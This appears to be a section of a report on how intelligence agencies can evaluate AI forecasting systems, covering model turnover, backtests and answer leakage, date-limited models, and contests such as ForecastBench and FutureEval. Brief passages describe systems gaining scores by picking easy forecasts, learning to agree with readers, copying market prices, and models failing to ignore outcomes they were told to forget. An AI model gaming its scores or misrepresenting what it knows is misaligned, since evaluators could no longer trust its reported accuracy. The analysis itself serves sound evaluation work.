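Developers replace models so quickly that a model may be retired long before all its forecasts can be scored, a problem that rarely arises with human analysts. For example, a model might enter service on January 1, 2027, and give a probability for each of 200 events that could happen by the end of 2031. If it and each of its successors last nine months, the seventh model will be in service when the last questions close, and the one that made the forecasts will have been retired for more than four years.

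The questions that resolve early would give the agency a biased sample. Suppose 80 of the 200 events eventually happen, spread evenly over the five years, and 12 of them happen while the first model is in service. None of the other questions can close yet, because those events still have until 2031 to happen. The early record therefore consists entirely of events that happened, and scoring forecasts against it favors anyone who gives high probabilities.

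| Forecaster | Brier score on the 12 events settled after nine months | Brier score on all 200 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Says 40% every time | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Says 90% every time | 0.01 | 0.49 |

After nine months the alarmist who always says 90% looks nearly perfect. After five years its score is far worse than a coin toss.

To avoid this, the agency could also ask for the probability that each event happens within nine months. It could then score all 200 answers when the nine months end, with 12 events that happened and 188 that did not. This is a fair test of nine-month forecasts, but it may be a poor guide to the accuracy of five-year ones. For example, the American forecast of Soviet missile numbers made in October 1963 was accurate for two years and then much too low.

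Faster purchasing shortens a model's forecasting record even further. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in June that the agency had often needed three years or more to acquire and approve new technology, and now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. His speech, CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), makes a good case for the change, since the old process delivered outdated tools. If a new version came out every nine months, a model that took three years to buy would arrive four versions behind. But it could have three years of scored forecasts, while a model bought in six months could have only six months of them. Ratcliffe also promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct", which is harder when the agency learns of a model's error only after replacing the model.

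Agencies can also stop using a model for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. Defense One reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after the company declined to ease restrictions on their use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the order in court. Ellis did not name the company, but said the CIA wanted several vendors so that no single one could constrain its use of AI.

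### What a predecessor's record says

When a human analyst retires, nobody credits the replacement with the old analyst's record. There is more reason to credit a new AI model with its predecessor's record, because the two often come from the same developer and share much of their training data and methods, but that record is only a starting point for judging the new model.

An agency could use earlier replacements to estimate how well a model's record predicts the performance of its successor. Suppose it has tested five versions on similar three-month questions, and the four replacements changed the Brier score by −0.020, −0.010, −0.015 and +0.005 (lower scores are better). The average improvement is 0.010, so if the current model scores 0.16, the best guess for the next is 0.15. But the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.011, so the next model could easily be no better than the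 current one. Four replacements are also too few to rule out a much larger change, especially if the developer has switched to a new training method.

Running the old and new models side by side on the same questions for a few months would give better evidence, but the agency would also have to keep everything else the same. A model's forecasts depend on its instructions, its search tools and the documents it can read, so a new version with better access to the news might improve only because of that access. According to Carahsoft's summary, the June memorandum bars vendors from modifying a system in service without the government's knowledge and approval, so the agency should at least know which version made each forecast.

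Applying corrections for an old model's known faults to a new version is riskier than carrying over general trust. If the old model was underconfident, the agency might have learned to raise the model's 70% forecasts to 84%, using the formula from the Canadian study with an exponent of 2. If the developer fixes the underconfidence in the next version, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, the old correction would make those forecasts worse, adding about 0.02 to their expected Brier score. American estimators made a similar mistake when they carried lessons from one period of Soviet missile building into the next.

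### A thousand copies of one analyst

An agency can run a thousand copies of a model at once, but the copies learned from the same data and will tend to make the same mistakes. The design effect, which reduces the value of correlated questions, applies to correlated answers too. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

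independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth two independent forecasters, and more copies add almost nothing, since the total can never exceed $1/\rho$. Five different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.8. These correlations are invented, and an agency would have to measure the real ones on resolved questions.

Pfaff recommends combining several models with human judgment so that analysts do not all converge on the most common interpretation. Using several vendors, as the CIA wants to do, could help, although Ellis wanted this for a different reason. Models from different companies may still share errors because the companies train them on much of the same text.

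Shared errors could also make agencies less likely to catch one another's mistakes. If every agency had drafted its part of the 2002 Iraq estimate with the same model, the State Department's dissent would have been less likely, and readers could have mistaken the agreement for confirmation. An agency's own review could also miss errors if one model both drafts the key judgments and checks them against the tradecraft standards.

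When one model writes for every desk, evaluators can use its record on Sudan as some evidence about its work on China. They would still need to check each subject separately, since a model may know much more about some countries than others.

### Training towards the score

A developer can train a system to do better on almost any measure, including the report grades discussed earlier. Training on the Brier score is safer than training on most measures, because an honest probability gets the best expected score. But if the system also chooses which forecasts to include in its reports, it can improve its average by choosing easier ones, so training would favor safe predictions even if every probability was honest. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the questions.

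Other measures would distort assessments in other ways. A system trained on readers' ratings could learn to agree with its readers. If evaluators rewarded consistent answers, a developer could train the system to give the same wrong number however evaluators worded the question, and they would learn less from asking it repeatedly.

Scores can mislead even if nobody trains on them directly. A developer might build 20 versions of a system, test them all on the same questions and release the one that scores highest. Suppose the versions are equally good and luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.01. The winner will then look better than it is by about 0.019 on average, which is more than the difference in score between saying 70% and 80% in the previous section's example. Testing the winner on new questions would remove this advantage.

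An agency's own working habits can have a similar effect. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. The argument is about human judgment, but it also applies to choosing a model. If analysts keep picking the system that writes the quickest and clearest drafts, the agency will end up with a system that is good at writing them, whether or not it forecasts well.

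## Testing AI on past events after its training cutoff

An agency choosing between two AI systems this month cannot wait five years to see which forecasts better, but it can test both on past events, as long as neither system has had access to the outcomes. Researchers call this a backtest. It relies on each model's training cutoff, the date its training data end.

### How a backtest works

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ran a backtest with current models. They chose a date after the models' pretraining cutoffs, July 1, 2026, and assembled 287 yes-or-no questions that someone could have asked that day. One was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The quarter was over by July 1, but the official figure did not come out until August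 13.

The models could search only material published before July 1. This included about 20 million news pages captured by that date, old versions of Wikipedia articles, and live web pages that another model had screened. Each model gave a probability for each question, except that two OpenAI models declined to answer some political questions. The researchers already had the outcomes, so they could score the forecasts immediately.

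The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.17 with search and 0.21 without it (always forecasting 50% scores 0.25). On 54 questions that matched contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, the leading models did about as well as the market price. Search improved forecasts in most subjects, but in geopolitics it helped little on average and made some models' forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues think this is because coverage before a geopolitical event consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. If so, an AI system that reads more news about Taiwan may not forecast events there any better.

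Backtesting is attractive because it is fast. A developer can change a system in the morning and have hundreds of scored forecasts by evening. If the model's cutoff is several years old, the test can include forecasts that look several years ahead, as many intelligence estimates do. But the scores mean little if information about the outcomes reaches the model by any route, a problem called leakage.

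### Questions that give away the answer

People who write questions about the past know what happened, and it is hard to keep that knowledge from shaping the questions. Someone testing a forecaster on the world as of May 1950 would surely ask whether North Korea would attack the South that summer, a danger on which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had not written an assessment. The question would give the forecaster a hint, because the tester would already have identified the danger to ask about, which is one of the hardest parts of the analyst's job.

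Paleka and colleagues found many such hints in a set of questions that a language model had generated from news articles. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. To measure the problem, they trained a small 2021 model on some of the questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any news. It picked the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

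Other questions could only have resolved one way by the time of the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester in 2025 could use the question because her death had settled it. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knew the test was in 2025 could work out that the answer had to be no. The same bias made the alarmist look more accurate in the nine-month example, where only the events that happened early could be scored. Paleka and colleagues found that questions whose answers could be deduced this way made up at least 3.8% of one published set and at least 10% of another. If a model answered that 10% perfectly and scored 0.20 on everything else, its overall score would be 0.18. The improvement of 0.02 is twice the difference between the scores of the analysts who said 80% and 70%.

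The remedy is to include a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the day of the test. Writing questions by a fixed rule also helps. Wang and colleagues set thresholds such as the 0.6% using only figures published before July 1, so the outcome could not influence them, but they acknowledge that people or models that had access to the outcomes wrote some of their questions.

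### Search results from after the date

Many backtests let a model search the web with a date filter meant to exclude pages published after a chosen date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether these filters work. They ran 10 to 20 searches for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded the pages for information from after that day.

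| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly pointed to the answer or revealed it | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile test database that dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but a snippet among its related stories was about a December 2023 launch. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't solve the problem, because a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

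Even an omission can leak the answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. It listed no such war, so a model could infer that there hadn't been one.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much leaked answers matter by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as with no pages. With only pages that revealed the answer or strongly pointed to it, the score was 0.108. A careless tester could mistake a model that knew almost nothing for an excellent forecaster. But this is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose questions with at least one revealing page, and in an ordinary backtest the model would see those pages mixed with many clean ones.

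Search rankings can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became widely known only after the pandemic began. Each page may be genuine and correctly dated, so no filter on the pages would detect the leak.

A frozen archive avoids most of these problems. *FutureSim* (2026) uses one with about 7 million news articles, blocks access to the web, and releases new articles daily over 88 simulated days. But a model can find only what someone collected. In the test by Wang and colleagues, this limitation made surprisingly little difference overall. Their archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement that models got from the archive and screened web search together. The small difference also suggests that little information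 from later dates got past the screening.

### Cutoffs that let later information through

Developers publish a model's training cutoff mainly to tell users when its knowledge becomes unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the model learned nothing after that date. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and its output normally included no knowledge of later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it generated the answer that Presidents Biden and Xi had met in San Francisco on November 15. They concede that this might have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a meeting.

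Information from after a model's training cutoff can reach it when the developer trains it further on people's preferences among its answers, or through the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. One set of instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

A model's release date is a safer boundary, because developers rarely change a version after releasing it. But using the release date leaves few questions for new models, and none that require forecasting years ahead. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after July 1, 2026, so the researchers had to rely on the stated cutoffs. They point out that, without search, even the best model did only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. That makes it very unlikely that the models had memorized most of the outcomes,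 but they could still have memorized a few.

### Telling a model to forget

Testers would have far more test questions if they could use events from before the cutoff and tell the model to ignore what it had learned about them. An agency could then give a model the evidence available in September 1962 and see whether it predicted Soviet missiles in Cuba.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can set aside what they know. The researchers gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, of which 201 had resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 after every model's cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. A model that could set aside what it knew should have scored about the same on both groups.

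Even with the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions than on the newer ones. The instruction removed only 48% of the gap, leaving a difference of 0.064 to 0.097, depending on the type of model and the prompt. The newer questions do not seem to have been much harder, because human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one.

Questions that resolved in late 2024 provide a further check, because DeepSeek-V3.2 could have learned the outcomes in training and GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, could not. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

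Some of the leakage was obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 at 100%, explaining that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the expansion, though neither had done so by January 1. Usually, a reader could not have spotted the leakage. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98% of the explanations contained no information from after the date, yet the gap remained. Models trained to reason at length included slightly less later information in their explanations than the others did, but had larger gaps.

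The gap was 0.111 for politics and geopolitics and only 0.010 for business. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn the outcomes of elections and similar events thoroughly because they get so much coverage, while few documents mention a particular business figure. This is plausible, although the comparison with human forecasters covered all subjects together, so the later geopolitical questions may also have been somewhat harder. If the explanation is right, the famous wars and crises that an agency would most like to use are especially poor material for this kind of test.

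### Separating leakage from recent knowledge

A common way to detect leakage is to check whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have learned the answers. Relative to a human crowd's forecasts, four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. An analyst who stopped reading the news would likewise forecast next month better than next year.

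Zhang and Stadie also prove that a tester cannot separate leakage from this legitimate advantage using the model's scores alone, no matter how many questions there are. The tester needs something outside the backtest to compare those scores with.

They also work out how much a partial memory can improve a score. Suppose a model's honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. Half a memory has removed three quarters of the error. In general, moving a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome removes

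$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

of the squared error. The saving is largest when the honest forecast would have been badly wrong. Leakage therefore does most to hide a model's failure to foresee surprises, which is what an intelligence agency most needs to find out.

If testers know the training cutoff accurately, they can check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after it. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model remembered the outcomes of earlier events, because accuracy based on legitimate knowledge should decline gradually as events get further from the cutoff.

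The other comparison is with a second model that could not have learned any of the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. In an invented example where lower scores are better, the model under test scores 0.14 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on events after it. The second model scores 0.17 and 0.21 on the same two groups. The first model's score worsened by 0.06 and the second's by 0.04, so the estimated effect of leakage is 0.02. Adding this to the first model's score on the earlier events gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.16. The second model need not be as good as the first, but the correction will be wrong if its knowledge becomes outdated at a different rate.

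Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leakage on purpose. They trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about forecasting questions, but included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. One document giving the outcome improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The cutoff method detected the planted leakage but overestimated its average effect as 0.052, when the true figure was 0.024. This was partly because most of the planted outcomes were "no", which also biased the model toward "no" on new questions.

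The researchers then applied the methods to leading models, using 1,646 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test of AI forecasters. Only GPT-5.5 showed a significant sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff compared with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time. That estimate used only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the jump was smaller and could have been due to chance when GPT-5.5 was compared with other companies' models. Five other models showed no significant leakage after the researchers adjusted their scores using a second model.

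These results suggest that there were no large leaks, but they don't rule out small ones. The tests could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. Two systems can easily differ by less than that, so undetected leakage could reverse their ranking.

### Forecasting a war as it unfolded

Researchers can test a model on the kind of events that strategic assessments cover by using a crisis that began after its training cutoff. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses the 2026 Iran war. The researchers picked eleven moments between February 27 and March 6 and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each question, five models received news reports dated before the relevant moment and gave a probability.

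The researchers scored each forecast as 1 minus its distance from the outcome, so higher scores are better and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects (0.79) and worst on political signals and on the war's spread to other countries (0.67 each).

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Will major energy importers look for other suppliers? | 0.91 |
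| Will Iran retaliate militarily for the first strikes? | 0.88 |
| Will the United States strike Iran directly? (asked the day before) | 0.81 |
| Could the United States deploy ground forces? | 0.38 |
| Will the EU or UN push for negotiations after Iran's apology to its neighbors? | 0.33 |
| Will Iran withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments? | 0.18 |

The last score means that the models gave Iran's withdrawal from the treaty an average probability of 82%, but Iran had not withdrawn when the researchers checked. The models had treated a formal treaty decision as an almost automatic consequence of the war. The high scores are less impressive than they look, because it is easy to forecast that countries will look for other suppliers after Qatar stops producing gas. The scoring method also rewards overconfidence, and many questions had no deadline or used vague words such as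 "could".

Some of the forecasts were hard to reconcile. The day before the attack, GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran and a 60% chance that it would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave 75% and 65%. The researchers had asked the two questions separately.

The study seems to contain a leak of its own. In the February 28 test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether Iran would retaliate. Its answer mentioned that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, but the study's timeline dates his appointment to March 3. News sites may have updated their articles before the researchers downloaded them. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance, the highest of the five models, and got the best score on the question.

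One war is also a narrow basis for a conclusion. If the correlation between questions were only 0.2, the 42 questions would be worth about five independent ones. The researchers chose this crisis after it had become a war, which favors a model that always expects escalation. They would also need to include crises that did not escalate to test whether a model can tell the two kinds apart. Li, Li and Zhou are cautious about this and treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning. That reading suggests models can write sensible analysis of a war they have never read about, but it does not show how often their forecasts come true.

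### Models trained only on old text

Another solution is to train a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. Any later event is then a fair test, and the tester doesn't have to instruct the model to ignore later information. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024.

Limiting the main training text by date is fairly simple, because the web archive that Yan and colleagues used records when it captured each page. Teaching the model to follow instructions is harder, because the usual examples come from people or newer models, whose answers can reflect later events. The team therefore had a modern model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the document and a list of connecting words. This keeps out later facts, but a modern model also helped choose the documents and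 could have picked more of them on subjects that later became important.

They used the models to measure how much later knowledge improves forecasts of share prices from news headlines. A typical change in the clean models' ratings of the news corresponded to a 0.28% difference in the next day's return, compared with 0.33% for a model trained on text from the whole period. The gap is modest, but the headlines covered ordinary company news, and the study of simulated ignorance suggests that leakage is much worse for wars and elections.

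The main drawback is that these models are weak. They have 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. The 2024 version scored 24% on a standard test of academic knowledge with four choices per question, no better than guessing. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes versions with up to 4 billion parameters whose language skills approach those of ordinary models of similar size, but these are still too weak to use for strategic assessments.

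A weak model's forecasts are also poor evidence of how well a leading model would do. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents its models, including one whose training data ends in 1999, as a cautious baseline for measuring leakage, not as top performers. Retraining a leading model with an earlier cutoff would be expensive and would produce a different model from the one the agency wants to use.

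Date-limited models may be more useful for studying long-range forecasting itself. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes the largest, talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on text from before 1931. Its training text ends long before any AI developer's records begin. It predicts that a second world war is unlikely. That alone does not make it a bad forecaster, since a careful person in 1930 might have predicted the same.

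*Introducing talkie* reports that descriptions of real events become more surprising to the model after its training cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the surprise then levels off. The developers plan to measure how forecasts improve with model size and worsen for events further past the cutoff. Researchers could also use such a model to compare analytic methods on events spanning decades, for example by having it forecast the same events with and without analysis of competing hypotheses. They would still have to keep hindsight from influencing which questions they ask.

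## Testing AI on events that have not yet happened

In a live test, AI systems record forecasts of future events, and testers score them once the outcomes are known. Because nobody knows the outcomes when the questions are written, hindsight can't shape the questions and a search engine can't reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard but too slow for judging new models quickly. A live test takes as long as its forecasts look ahead, so the two main public contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, rely mostly on events that resolve within weeks or months. Both descend from IARPA's tournaments and compare AI systems with top human forecasters.

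### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The human benchmark is 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024. Members of the public also took part.

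The superforecasters answered different questions from today's AI systems, so comparing raw Brier scores would be unfair. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis, explains how ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty on market questions. It subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds the market's average error across all rounds, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to an index on which higher is better:

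$$100\left(1-\sqrt{-0.0173+0.0769}\right) \approx 75.6$$

A forecaster who always says 50% scores about 50 on the index. Comparing scores from different dates can be misleading. Between April and August, the market's average error rose by 37%, and the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although their forecasts hadn't changed.

### How AI systems caught up

In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, behind superforecasters and ahead of every language model. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model in that comparison, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

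AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In August it scored 76.6 on those questions, and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

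"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The p-values ranged from 0.14 for Google DeepMind to 0.41 for Cassi, so the data were consistent with either equal accuracy or a modest gap.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. People can also now use AI when they forecast. Metaculus (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

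### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a ranking of major models given the same prompt, tournaments for developers' own systems ("bots"), and human benchmarks. Its human comparison is fairer because people and AI systems answer the same questions at nearly the same time.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 questions that counted. Ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy and clear explanations, answered a random sample of 99. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

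Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so a bot could not earn a place through luck on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, it took each team's median forecast. If the event happens, the bot team scores

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pros' probability}}$$

and if it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities that the two teams gave to its not happening. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros say 75%. The bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it does not. If 75% is the true probability, they lose by 5 points on average.

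| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus's Ben Wilson reported the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, posted on December 1, 2026. The gap is tiny, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The comparison could therefore have missed a bot team that always said 60% when the true probability was 75%.

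The best individual Pros remain ahead of the best individual bots. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The bot team did worse as more bots were added, and all 274 combined lost to the Pros by 12 points.

Forecasting accuracy now also depends on the software around the model. In early tournaments, simple bots that gave a leading model some news and a single prompt often came near the top. In spring 2026, the best of Metaculus's own simple bots finished 18th. An agency that asks an ordinary chatbot for a forecast should therefore not expect the accuracy of a contest winner, although *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind.

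Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the site's human users. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In the spring Cup, people came first and second and an AI system came third. That contest had only about fifty questions (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*), so luck could easily have changed the order.

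None of these contests compares AI systems with specialists such as professional China analysts. A 2022 forecasting tournament on long-term risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, provides some indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. If the same is true of geopolitics, a system that matches superforecasters probably matches specialists who use only public information. Specialists with secret information may be harder to match.

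Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may offer a more direct comparison, because it puts expert forecasts of six political events beside those of three AI companies.

### Copying the market

ForecastBench's question sets include the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system can get a respectable score by repeating it. Dominus calculates that repeating the price would have earned 70.9 on the index in August. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better. Cassi's system beat that score by 5.7 points, and the superforecasters beat it by 4.7.

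Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none were significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because they had been given an older and less accurate price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each would have been significantly better than the price if tested alone.

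Weaker systems depend heavily on the market price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without it, and their median score is 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without. These models can't search the news, so a system that can would probably lose less. But an analyst who wants to know whether a general in a small country will back a coup usually has no market price to give the system.

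It is hard to tell how much the better systems copy market prices. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. An independent forecaster would often be close to the price too, especially since about half the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right.

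FutureEval gives better evidence of independent skill because it hides the Pros' forecasts. In the original 2024 design, Metaculus also compared forecasts made before the site's crowd forecast became public. A bot can still search for a betting market on the same event.

### Geopolitics and longer horizons

An intelligence agency would most want results for geopolitical questions alone, but neither the July announcement about ForecastBench nor Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament gives a separate score for those questions.

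ForecastBench separates market questions from dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, because they reward looking up many figures and calculating base rates. AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May, before any had done so on market questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment complained that people were citing an early leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, as proof of parity. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

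Even a question about a war may require little political judgment if it is drawn from a dataset. The number of armed clashes in Sudan next month will often be close to this month's, so a system can extrapolate from past counts. A ceasefire may depend on one commander's decision, and there may be no useful past data for predicting it. In the Iran war study, models also did better on economic effects than on political signals.

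In FutureEval's spring tournament, the bot team beat the Pros by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against giving this breakdown by question type much weight, and there were only nine multiple-choice questions, so the results are at most weak evidence that bots are better with figures than with decisions.

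The forecasting horizons are also short. Every scored question in the spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026. A new system can join ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days, and its rank at that point can reflect only events from those 50 days. Nobody will know until 2029 how well the best systems of 2026 forecast events three years ahead.

### From a forecasting score to a whole assessment

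An agency has good reason to take a leading AI system's probability seriously if its question resembles the ones in these contests, such as whether a parliament will ratify a treaty by March. On such questions, AI forecasts are nearly as good as those of the best people, and they are much cheaper and faster to get. Strategic assessments also contain other kinds of judgment, and skill at forecasting may not carry over to them.

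Many of those judgments are conditional, like ODNI's forecast of Chinese cyber attacks if the United States intervened over Taiwan. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People at the institute told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They are working on a better test.

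Policymakers usually want to know what their own action would cause. Conditional forecasts can mislead them about this, as with the planned market on American troops in Saudi Arabia, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of a group of governments are in serious trouble and half are stable, and Washington gives aid to 80% of the troubled ones and 10% of the stable ones. Aid reduces the risk of falling from 50% to 40% for a troubled government and from 5% to 4% for a stable one. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds apart will be calibrated if they give governments with aid a 36% chance of falling and those without it a 13% chance. A minister could easily conclude from these forecasts that aid brings governments down, even though it makes both kinds less likely to fall.

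An AI system can reduce this problem by making separate forecasts for more combinations of circumstances than a human team could manage. These forecasts are hard to check because at most one of the combinations will occur. Alexander reports that the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This can test whether a system understands cause and effect in the game, but real governments are much harder to model.

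Contest organizers also choose the questions, as they did in IARPA's tournaments, so a good score doesn't show that a system would raise the most important danger in its own report. Paleka and colleagues add that forecasting sites favor topics that interest competitive forecasters. They also see little evidence that skill on current benchmarks carries over to other forecasting.

Forecasters may be particularly weak at predicting sudden change. Alexander points out that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in November. A single 5% event proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a real fault. Abbot Smith found a similar fault in the Soviet estimates.

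No published study seems to have scored whole geopolitical reports by AI systems against later events, or scored forecasts such systems made several years in advance. Li and colleagues came closest in their work on the Iran war. They asked the models five broad questions about the conflict as well as the 42 they could score. In early answers the models predicted rapid containment, and in later ones they described a conflict becoming entrenched across the region. The researchers interpreted these answers without grading them, and archived the full text so that others can compare it with the war's outcome.
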